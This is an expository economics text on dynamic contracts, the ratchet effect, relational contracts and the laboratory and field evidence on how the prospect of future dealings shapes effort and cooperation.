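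Since the city doesn't know the contractor's type, a low-cost contractor can pose as a high-cost one. It reaches a cost of 9 with an effort of 0.5, which costs it 0.125, and keeps 0.375 of the 0.5 fee. In a one-year relationship, the city can prevent this by offering a fee of 0.5 for a cost of 9 and 0.875 for a cost of 8.5.

These fees no longer work if there is a second year and the city cannot commit to its second-year fee in advance. A contractor that delivers 8.5 in the first year reveals that it is low-cost, and the city cuts its fee to 0.5 in the second. A low-cost contractor that poses as high-cost earns 0.375 in both years. To get it to reveal its cost, the city must pay a first-year fee of 0.875 + 0.375β, which is 1.21 at β = 0.9.

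That fee can attract the high-cost contractor, which can get its cost down to 8.5 with an effort of 1.5, collect the fee and quit before the second year. The effort costs it 1.125, so it gains whenever the fee is higher than that, which happens when β is above 2/3. Raising the fee for a cost of 9 doesn't help, because it gives the low-cost contractor an equally large extra reason to pose as a high-cost one.

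If the city can commit, it makes the one-year offer twice and ignores what it has learned. Laffont and Tirole show that this is the best policy for a regulator that can commit. A low-cost contractor earns 0.375 in each year, so its discounted total is 0.375(1 + β), the same as it would get without commitment. With commitment, however, half of the rent arrives in the second year, when a contractor that has quit cannot collect it.

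Under this remedy, the city pays 0.875 in the second year for a service it knows it could have for 0.5. A new council would be tempted to cut the fee, and Laffont and Tirole justify their assumption of no commitment by noting that one administration cannot bind the next. In 1987, David Baron and David Besanko examined a weaker promise, under which the regulator only has to treat the firm fairly in the second period. They found that firms could then reveal their costs in the first period.

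Without any commitment, the city can separate the two contractors only by asking for costs that are further apart than is efficient. When their inherent costs differ by Δ, the costs it asks for must differ by at least β(1 − Δ/2). For the two bus contractors at β = 0.9, the gap must be at least 0.675, while the efficient gap is 0.5. If their inherent costs differed by only 0.01, the required gap would be about 0.9, so one would have to work far too hard or the other far too little.

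The required gap therefore widens as contractors become more alike, and it is proportional to β. Laffont and Tirole prove that if inherent costs can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme leads every firm to reveal its own. If a scheme sorts firms into groups, with each group delivering one cost, those costs must be at least β/a apart, where a is the steepness of effort costs. (Laffont and Tirole write δ for the discount factor and use β for the firm's inherent cost.)

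When the regulator's uncertainty is small, the best simple scheme sets the same first-period cost target for every firm. Low-cost firms then slack off, while the least efficient firms work harder than they would if the regulator could observe effort. In an example with evenly spread inherent costs and quadratic effort costs, the ratchet effect misallocates effort among firms, but average effort is no lower than in a one-period contract.

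Workers have long understood the problem. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

In Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm and a worker may meet for infinitely many periods, and only the worker knows how productive they are. As both become extremely patient, if the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers the same contract whatever the worker's productivity, and never learns it. If the worker is likely to be productive, the firm instead sets terms that drive an unproductive worker out at the start.

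### A job of unknown difficulty

The bus contractor had private information from the start, but the same problem can arise when both sides begin equally ignorant. In *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018), a principal hires a risk-averse agent for a job that may be easy or hard, such as running a newly installed machine. Neither knows which, and both learn from the results. The principal can commit to only one period's pay at a time, and sets it just high enough to keep an agent who shares its view of the job's difficulty.

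Suppose the agent shirks when the principal expects work, and the job goes badly. The principal takes the result as evidence that the job is hard. The agent knows that shirking was partly to blame, and so remains more optimistic than the principal. Next period the principal offers terms generous enough for a hard job, and the agent keeps the extra pay.

One of Bhaskar and Mailath's numerical examples uses these chances of success.

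| | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 75% | 50% |
| Agent shirks | 50% | 25% |

Suppose effort lowers the agent's satisfaction by 1 unit, and both sides initially think the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the agent works, both raise their estimate that the job is easy to 60% after a success and lower it to 33% after a failure. If the agent secretly shirks, the principal revises the same way, but the agent's estimate becomes 67% after a success and 40% after a failure. After either outcome, the shirking agent's estimate exceeds the principal's by 1/15, or about 7 percentage points.

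Working raises the chance of success by a quarter, so a one-period contract must make success worth 4 units of satisfaction more than failure. An agent who is one fifteenth more optimistic than the principal expects to succeed one time in 60 more often, which is worth 4/60, or about 0.067. If the agent does not discount, the first contract in a two-period job must therefore reward work by 1.067 instead of 1.

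Bhaskar and Mailath prove that this advantage does not fade in a long job, even though both sides eventually learn the truth. A small advantage in the last period forces the principal to offer stronger incentives in the period before. Stronger incentives make optimism more valuable in that period, so the one before it needs stronger incentives still. In a variant without this feedback, they show that the total gain from shirking once stays below a fixed limit however long the job lasts.

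In the example, the growth in incentives exactly offsets the convergence of beliefs. Each further period adds another fifteenth to the reward that work requires today, so a ten-period job needs 1.6. With discounting and no end date, the required reward is

1 + β/(15(1 − β)).

| Agent's β | Required reward for working | Cost of risk, relative to a one-period job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.1 |
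| 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.27 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 7.60 | 58 |

*Effort costs 1, and both sides think the job equally likely to be easy or hard. The last column assumes that the cost of risk rises with the square of the reward.*

A patient agent was cheaper to motivate in the seller's binding contract, where the cost of risk fell in proportion to 1 − β. Here, the cost of risk rises without limit as β approaches 1. Bhaskar and Mailath show that in a job with an end date, expected pay rises at least in proportion to the time remaining for any risk-averse agent, and exponentially if the agent's utility is the logarithm of pay.

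The problem is smaller when the parties already know the job well. If both are 95% sure that it is easy, the required reward at β = 0.9 is 1.14 instead of 1.60. The problem can also reverse if other employers would pay more for someone who appears to find the work easy, because an agent who fails then loses outside offers, as with career concerns. In the example, shirking remains attractive as long as an easy job raises the agent's outside option by less than the cost of effort.

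A principal in a long relationship should not try to get effort in every period. An agent who shirks now gains later only in periods when the principal pays for effort, so a stretch of flat pay makes earlier effort cheaper to obtain. The principal loses output during that stretch, and it is hard to say when it should come. In Bhaskar and Mailath's calculations with the chances of success above, a different principal hires the agent each period, and both sides are 65% sure at the start that the job is easy. The first principal pays for effort if the job lasts one, two or four periods, but not if it lasts three or five.

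Another remedy, which Bhaskar studied in earlier work, is a long-term contract with full commitment. If the second period's terms are fixed in advance, the agent gains nothing by misleading the principal. But in the example, if those terms are set for even odds, an agent who has honestly failed once expects to lose a sixth of a unit by staying. The agent will want to quit, so either the contract must bind both sides or the principal must pay extra after failures.

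Strong incentives can also induce too much effort. Bhaskar and Mailath describe a two-period model by Bhaskar in which effort varies continuously and the principal cannot induce any intermediate level in the first period. Pay strong enough to deter shirking tempts the agent to overwork in that period and leave before the terms get harder, much as the high-cost bus contractor would take the fee and quit.

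### Work that ends the agent's usefulness

Some agents are no longer needed once they succeed, unlike a guard, who is needed again the next night. Powell (2019), in *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, considers foreign patrons who support a local government against insurgents, and related cases in foreign aid and proxy wars. The government may have little reason to finish the work if success creates a lasting problem for it and reduces its ability to impose costs on the patron.

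A simple version shows how this depends on patience. Suppose the government gains a = 0.5 a year from the patron's aid while the insurgency lasts. Ending the insurgency takes a single effort that costs c = 1, and leaves the government with a new burden of L = 0.1 a year, perhaps from sharing power. Let m be the harm per year that it could still do to the patron afterwards. The patron will not pay more than m a year to avoid that harm, so the government will finish the job only if

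β(m − a − L)/(1 − β) ≥ c.

If m is 0.85, this holds when β is at least 0.8, and patience helps in the usual way. If m is below 0.6, no level of patience is enough. With m = 0, finishing costs the government 1 + 0.6β/(1 − β) in total, which is 1.6 at β = 0.5, 6.4 at β = 0.9 and 60.4 at β = 0.99. The total rises with β because a more patient government puts more weight on the future payoffs it loses by finishing.

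Threatening to cut off the aid doesn't solve this, because a government that will lose the aid whether or not it wins would still rather avoid the effort and the new burden.

Yet both sides could gain from a deal. If the insurgency costs the patron 2 a year on top of the aid, then at β = 0.9 peace is worth 22.5 to the patron, far more than the 6.4 the government needs. But a patron that pays in advance may get nothing for the money, and if payment is due afterwards, the government cannot use the usual threat of future punishment against a patron that refuses. Powell concludes that the principal cannot get much effort in these circumstances and the problem persists.

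The condition implies two possible solutions. The patron could leave the government with some leverage over it, which raises m but keeps the patron exposed to harm. Or it could deposit the reward with a third party that both trust to judge whether the insurgency is over. At β = 0.9 the deposit would have to be at least 6.4, and the patron would need to find such a judge. If it could, a deal would be possible at any shared β above 0.35, and more patience would widen the range of possible deals.

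### Principals that learn by algorithm

Online platforms, sellers and tax authorities often don't know how people will respond to an offer or rule, so they use an algorithm that adjusts it based on past responses. An agent who expects this can respond in ways that mislead the algorithm.

Suppose a delivery platform offers a courier 1.5 for a shift that costs the courier 1 in effort. The platform's algorithm will then offer 1.1 for every later shift if the courier accepts and 2 if the courier refuses. By refusing, the courier loses 0.5 today and gains 0.9 in every later shift. If the algorithm changes its offer at the next shift, a courier with β above 0.36 refuses.

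Now let the algorithm wait D shifts before acting on the response, and offer 1.5 in the meantime whatever the courier does. Refusing is then worthwhile only if

0.9 × β^D/(1 − β) > 0.5.

A delay of two shifts is enough to make the courier answer honestly at β = 0.5, but it takes 28 shifts at β = 0.9 and 517 at β = 0.99. The 28-shift delay in effect lowers the courier's discount factor, because it makes a courier with β = 0.9 respond as one with β = 0.34 would to an algorithm that reacts immediately.

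Nika Haghtalab, Thodoris Lykouris, Sloan Nietert and Alexander Wei developed this idea into a general method in 2022, in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-Myopic Agents*. (In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move and the other responds.) They start with an algorithm designed for agents who consider only the current round and slow its reactions, so that far-sighted agents gain little from misleading it. They also make it robust to the small distortions that remain. They apply the method to pricing, placing security patrols and strategic classification.

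Slower reactions also mean slower learning. With a 28-shift delay, the platform pays 1.5 for 27 more shifts than it otherwise would, when 1.1 would have been enough. It therefore spends an extra 10.8 to learn one thing about one courier. A platform with many similar couriers can reduce this cost by using what it learns from some of them to decide what to offer the others.

The platform must also keep to the slow schedule after it has learned something useful. This promise is weaker than the one the city could not make to its bus contractor, because the platform only has to ignore its information for a while. The more patient the agent is, the longer the platform has to wait. For sellers who set prices by algorithm, the method fails when the buyer does not discount the future at all. Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed proved in 2013 that every pricing algorithm then loses revenue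 in proportion to the number of rounds.

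## What experiments and field data show

The thresholds assume that agents know the odds, calculate correctly and trust the other side to do the same. These assumptions are hard to check in an ordinary workplace. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that outsiders can rarely observe how patient the parties are, how likely the relationship is to continue, or what each side knows about the other's choices. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the chance of another round and control what players see. Most such experiments use the prisoner's dilemma and show players each other's choices after every round, so they test how the prospect of future rounds affects behavior without the complication of hidden effort.

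### A die in place of patience

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, recruited 390 undergraduates in Los Angeles to play in pairs through computer terminals. After each round, a roll of a four-sided die decided whether the pair played again, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. No two students met in more than one game, and nothing a student did could influence later partners, so any reward for cooperating had to come from within the game. Every 200 points were worth a dollar, and the average student earned about $19.

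Games that continue by chance also last longer, and people might cooperate more simply because they play more rounds together. Dal Bó therefore ran other sessions with a fixed, announced number of rounds, equal to the average in the games that a die roll could end.

| Average number of rounds | Random ending, first round | Known ending, first round | Known ending, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 10% |
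| 2 | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 11% |

*Share of students who cooperated, from the fourth game of each type onward.*

In the four-round game with a known end, cooperation fell to 11% by the last round, about the same as in a one-shot game. When a die roll decided whether there would be another round, 35% of students still cooperated in the fourth.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs that differ only slightly. In both, a lone defector gets 100 points and the partner gets 10. Mutual cooperation gives each player 65 points in the first set and 75 in the second, while mutual defection gives each 35 and 45. A player who defects on a cooperator therefore gains 35 points in the first set and 25 in the second, then loses 30 points in every later round because cooperation has ended. The critical discount factor is 35/65 = 0.54 in the first set and 25/55 = 0.45 in the second, so at a continuation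 probability of 1/2, only the second can support mutual cooperation. Both students cooperated in 19% of rounds in the second set, against 3% in the first. The threshold matters, but even above it most rounds fell short of mutual cooperation.

### Nobody had to wait

Dal Bó paid all the students at the end of a session that lasted about an hour, so they needed no patience, and he leaves time preference out of the analysis for that reason. The experiment measures how people respond to the chance that a relationship will continue, which is only one component of β, so the result is not evidence about patient people.

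In theory, only the product of the discount factor and the retention rate should matter, and Fréchette and Yuksel found this to be roughly true when they used shrinking payoffs to represent discounting. But shrinking payoffs copy the arithmetic of impatience without making anyone wait, and someone who heavily discounts next year's salary may behave differently from a student whose points shrink each round.

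Students' beliefs about how long the die would keep a game going were close to correct, and if anything slightly too short. When Dal Bó asked them, their average guesses were 1.96 rounds at a continuation probability of 1/2 and 3.81 at 3/4, against true averages of 2 and 4.

### Cooperation often fails above the threshold

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 studies. The studies cover 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, including games played only once.

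Early experiments found that a higher chance of future play raised cooperation modestly. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9, and first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. Their subjects played only one repeated game under each condition, against a programmed opponent. In the pooled data, the effect is also weak in people's first game but grows as they play more games.

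| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

*Estimated first-round cooperation with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.*

If people learn about jobs in the same way, recruits will respond less to a long horizon than workers who have already held several jobs.

The critical discount factor predicts when cooperation will fail better than when it will succeed. By the seventh game, 14% of players cooperate in the first round when β is too low to support cooperation. When β is high enough, only about half do, with 49% cooperating by the seventh game and 53% by the fifteenth. In Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, each subject played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and cooperation declined with experience wherever it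 could not be an equilibrium.

The threshold ignores what happens to someone who cooperates alone. Let g be the one-off gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector, both measured against what mutual cooperation adds each round. The critical discount factor is g/(1 + g), which does not contain ℓ. But a player who is unsure of the partner has to worry about ℓ. Suppose the partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the chance that the partner is a cooperator is at least

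(1 − β)ℓ / (1 − (1 − β)(1 + g − ℓ)).

| β | g | ℓ | Critical discount factor | Confidence needed | Cooperation in the seventh game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 5% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 23% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 80% | almost none |

*First-round cooperation in five of the pooled treatments.*

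In all five cases β is well above the critical discount factor, but the cases differ in how much confidence in the partner cooperation requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation is predicted slightly better by whether cooperating pays against a partner who is equally likely to be either type than by the critical discount factor. In the seventh game, 56% cooperated when it did pay by this test and 16% when it did not. Cooperation rates are high only when a player needs very little confidence, though the match is not perfect, as the two rows near 22% show.

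Experience changes that confidence even when the incentives in the next game stay the same. A player whose last partner started by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who is usually a different person. A player whose last game happened to run for 15 rounds instead of 5 is about 6 points more likely to cooperate, although the odds of the next game continuing after each round are unchanged.

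### What doubt does to the warehouse

The same difficulty affects the guard's relational contract. With withheld pay and dismissal, the guard walks the rounds first and finds out in the morning whether the owner pays. Let h be the probability, in the guard's mind, that the owner will keep the agreement. Otherwise the guard expects nothing. Walking costs c for certain, while the pay and the future at stake are real only with probability h, so the guard's condition becomes

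hq(b + βV) ≥ c.

The critical discount factor for the arrangement rises from c/(c + qS) to c/(c + hqS). In the warehouse it is 0.8 if the guard is certain of the owner, 0.83 if h is 0.8, and 0.89 if h is 0.5. At β = 0.8, any doubt makes sleeping the better choice. The thresholds derived earlier are therefore lower limits, and the discount factor must exceed them by some margin for the arrangement to survive doubt.

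A trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, resembles a principal relying on an agent more closely than a prisoner's dilemma does. Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim found that experienced subjects trusted more, and were more trustworthy, when the game ended at random than when the ending was known. In a 2015 study of contributions to a shared fund, Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues found no difference in total contributions between random and known endings. Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette found that cooperation falls as the public signal of what players did becomes less accurate.

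People also use simpler punishments than many that the folk theorems allow. In 15 of the 17 sets of estimates that Dal Bó and Fréchette collect, three rules account for most behaviour: always defect, cooperate until the first defection, and copy the partner's last move. These players could see each other's choices, so they did not need a tally like Radner's, and the estimates do not show whether people could follow one.

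### A labour market with and without a future

*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) studies the question with students in Zurich acting as employers and workers. Each session had 17 students and lasted 15 periods. Each period, a firm offered a wage and named the effort it wanted, and a worker who accepted chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Each point of effort earned the firm 10. The worker's cost rose progressively with effort, reaching 18 at the maximum. The firm had to pay the wage whatever effort the worker chose, so it could reward good work only by hiring the worker again on good terms.

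Brown and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, participants kept the same identity number throughout, so a firm could rehire a worker it trusted. In the second, the numbers changed every period, which made lasting relationships impossible. In the third, the computer enforced the effort the firm had asked for. They ran all three with 7 firms and 10 workers, in an experiment first published in 2004, and again with 10 firms and 7 workers.

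| Market | Arrangement | Effort | Wage | Firm's profit | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few jobs | Lasting identities | 6.9 | 40.1 | 29 | 29 |
| Too few jobs | New identities each period | 3.3 | 24.3 | 9 | 21 |
| Too few jobs | Enforced effort | 9.3 | 33.3 | 60 | 17 |
| Too few workers | Lasting identities | 6.7 | 54.2 | 13 | 44 |
| Too few workers | New identities each period | 4.9 | 41.6 | 8 | 35 |
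| Too few workers | Enforced effort | 9.6 | 72.6 | 23 | 56 |

*Averages over completed trades.*

When jobs were scarce, the chance of being rehired closed 60% of the gap in effort between the market without relationships and the one with enforcement. It closed only 40% of the gap in profit, because firms had to make the job worth keeping. They offered their current workers an average of 48.9, compared with 25.4 in offers open to anyone. This is the rent from the dismissal model, which firms paid without being told to.

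The theory of patience does not explain why this worked, because everyone knew that period 15 was the last. A selfish worker would choose the minimum effort then, firms would expect it, and the incentive to work would unravel back to the first period. The guard had a reason to work on a known last night because the owner still owed a bonus that depended on the inspection, but these workers already had their wage. Brown and colleagues explain the effort by saying that some workers are fair-minded and that selfish ones have reason to imitate them while good jobs are still available. In the market with changing identities, where workers gain nothing by imitating, roughly half of them still left the firm at least 30% of the gains from trade.

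Behaviour near the end fits this account. For the same offer, workers supplied about 0.4 points less effort in the last five periods when jobs were scarce, and 0.8 points less when workers were scarce. When identities changed, effort did not clearly drop. The experiment therefore measures the value of a relationship when people are unsure who is fair. A session took two hours, so the results have little to do with how patient the workers were.

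The market with too few workers tests Shapiro and Stiglitz's claim that unemployment disciplines workers. Effort under lasting identities was almost the same in both markets, 6.7 against 6.9, and Brown and colleagues conclude that unemployment is not necessary for discipline. But the threat of losing the relationship was weaker when workers were scarce. Lasting identities then added only 1.8 points of effort, compared with 3.6 when jobs were scarce. Workers accepted 98% of renewal offers when jobs were scarce but 72% when workers were, often leaving for another firm that paid at least as much. Competition for workers offset the weaker threat by raising wages, which workers repaid with more effort even without a future relationship. With only four or five sessions of each kind, the figures for how long relationships lasted are less reliable than those for effort.

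### Executives who are about to leave

Outside the laboratory, retirement is a foreseeable end to a career. In Holmstrom's model, a manager with K = 0.5 and β = 0.9 gains 0.82 in future wages from a unit of effort when many years remain, 0.45 when one working year remains after the current one, and nothing in the final year. The contract therefore has to provide more of the incentive as retirement approaches.

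Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, derive the general result that the best contract optimizes the total incentive from explicit pay and career concerns, so explicit incentives should be strongest for workers close to retirement. They find support for this prediction in the link between chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance.

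The evidence on executive pay shows what boards pay for but doesn't measure effort directly. Boards seem to act as if career concerns fade, which is consistent with the model, but pay could also become more sensitive to share prices late in a career for other reasons, such as an executive's growing influence over the board. The executives compared also differ in how much of their careers remains, but their patience is unknown. A very impatient 45-year-old manager would also need strong explicit incentives, and age alone would not identify that person.

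*The Impact of the Likelihood of Turnover on Executive Compensation* models the threat of dismissal, career concerns and performance pay as incentives that can substitute for one another. The model predicts weaker performance pay for chief executives who are likely to be dismissed and stronger performance pay for those likely to retire. The study estimates the probability of each kind of departure and compares it with how closely pay follows performance. The results are consistent with boards taking the likelihood of dismissal into account.

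The sign of that prediction depends on why dismissal is likely. If poor results lead to dismissal, a high probability of it gives the executive a strong incentive, as with the guard whom the owner inspects often. If a takeover would remove the executive whatever the results, the same probability lowers β, and performance pay should be stronger. An estimated probability of forced departure combines both kinds of dismissal unless researchers can separate them by cause.

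Brown and colleagues cite studies of ordinary workers' personnel records in which pay rises strongly with seniority but the rise has little to do with individual productivity. Lazear's deferred-pay argument predicts this pattern, but the records do not show whether deferred pay makes anyone work harder. Bonuses are more common where labour is scarce, as MacLeod and Malcomson's model would suggest. However, the data do not distinguish bonuses that the employer could have withheld from guaranteed ones, so they cannot confirm that the bonuses are part of a relational contract.

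### What Kenyan roses were worth

Field researchers can sometimes estimate the value of a relationship from what a firm gives up to keep it. Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria did this in a 2015 study of Kenyan exporters who supply roses to foreign buyers under agreements that courts do not effectively enforce. The exporters can also sell at auction, where prices vary by season. When the auction price rises above the agreed price, an exporter who still delivers to the buyer must value the relationship at least as much as the extra money it could have made at auction.

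If an exporter owes a buyer 10,000 flower stems at 0.20 each and the auction is paying 0.28, selling them at auction instead would earn an extra 800. An exporter who delivers therefore shows that the future relationship is worth at least 800. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that this value increases with the age of the relationship, and that it limits how much the two sides trade.

Macchiavello and Morjaria studied Kenyan rose exporters during the violence that followed the country's election at the end of 2007, which disrupted production for some of them. Those exporters did not have enough roses for all their buyers and had to choose whom to supply. Relative to what buyers normally received, deliveries were highest in relationships of middling age. New relationships were not yet worth much, and in the oldest ones the buyer had already formed its opinion of the exporter. This matches the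 career-concerns result that effort fades once a reputation settles. Macchiavello and Morjaria conclude that models concerned only with enforcement or only with insurance cannot explain the pattern.

The price comparison gives a lower bound on the value of the relationship, which is β/(1 − β) times the gain per period, but it does not identify β. An exporter may be reliable because it is patient or because its buyer is lucrative. In the example, a relationship that yields the exporter 50 a week meets the bound only if the weekly β is at least 0.94, while one that yields 100 needs only 0.89.

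### Testing the decay of skill

None of these experiments varies the retention rate γ. The students' points did not build up a skill, and the workers in Zurich began every period with the same ability. The field studies measure the age or value of a relationship but not how fast a skill or qualification fades, so the evidence bears on β and on beliefs about the other side.

An experimenter could set γ as easily as the chance of another round, by letting a known fraction of earlier "training" carry over. This would make it possible to compare the patient but forgetful receptionist with the impatient one who has a good memory. With the same costs and supplement as before, beginners of both kinds should make the same choice between learning and faking. But if both start with 5 points of skill and the pass mark is 5, only the one with the good memory should maintain that skill.
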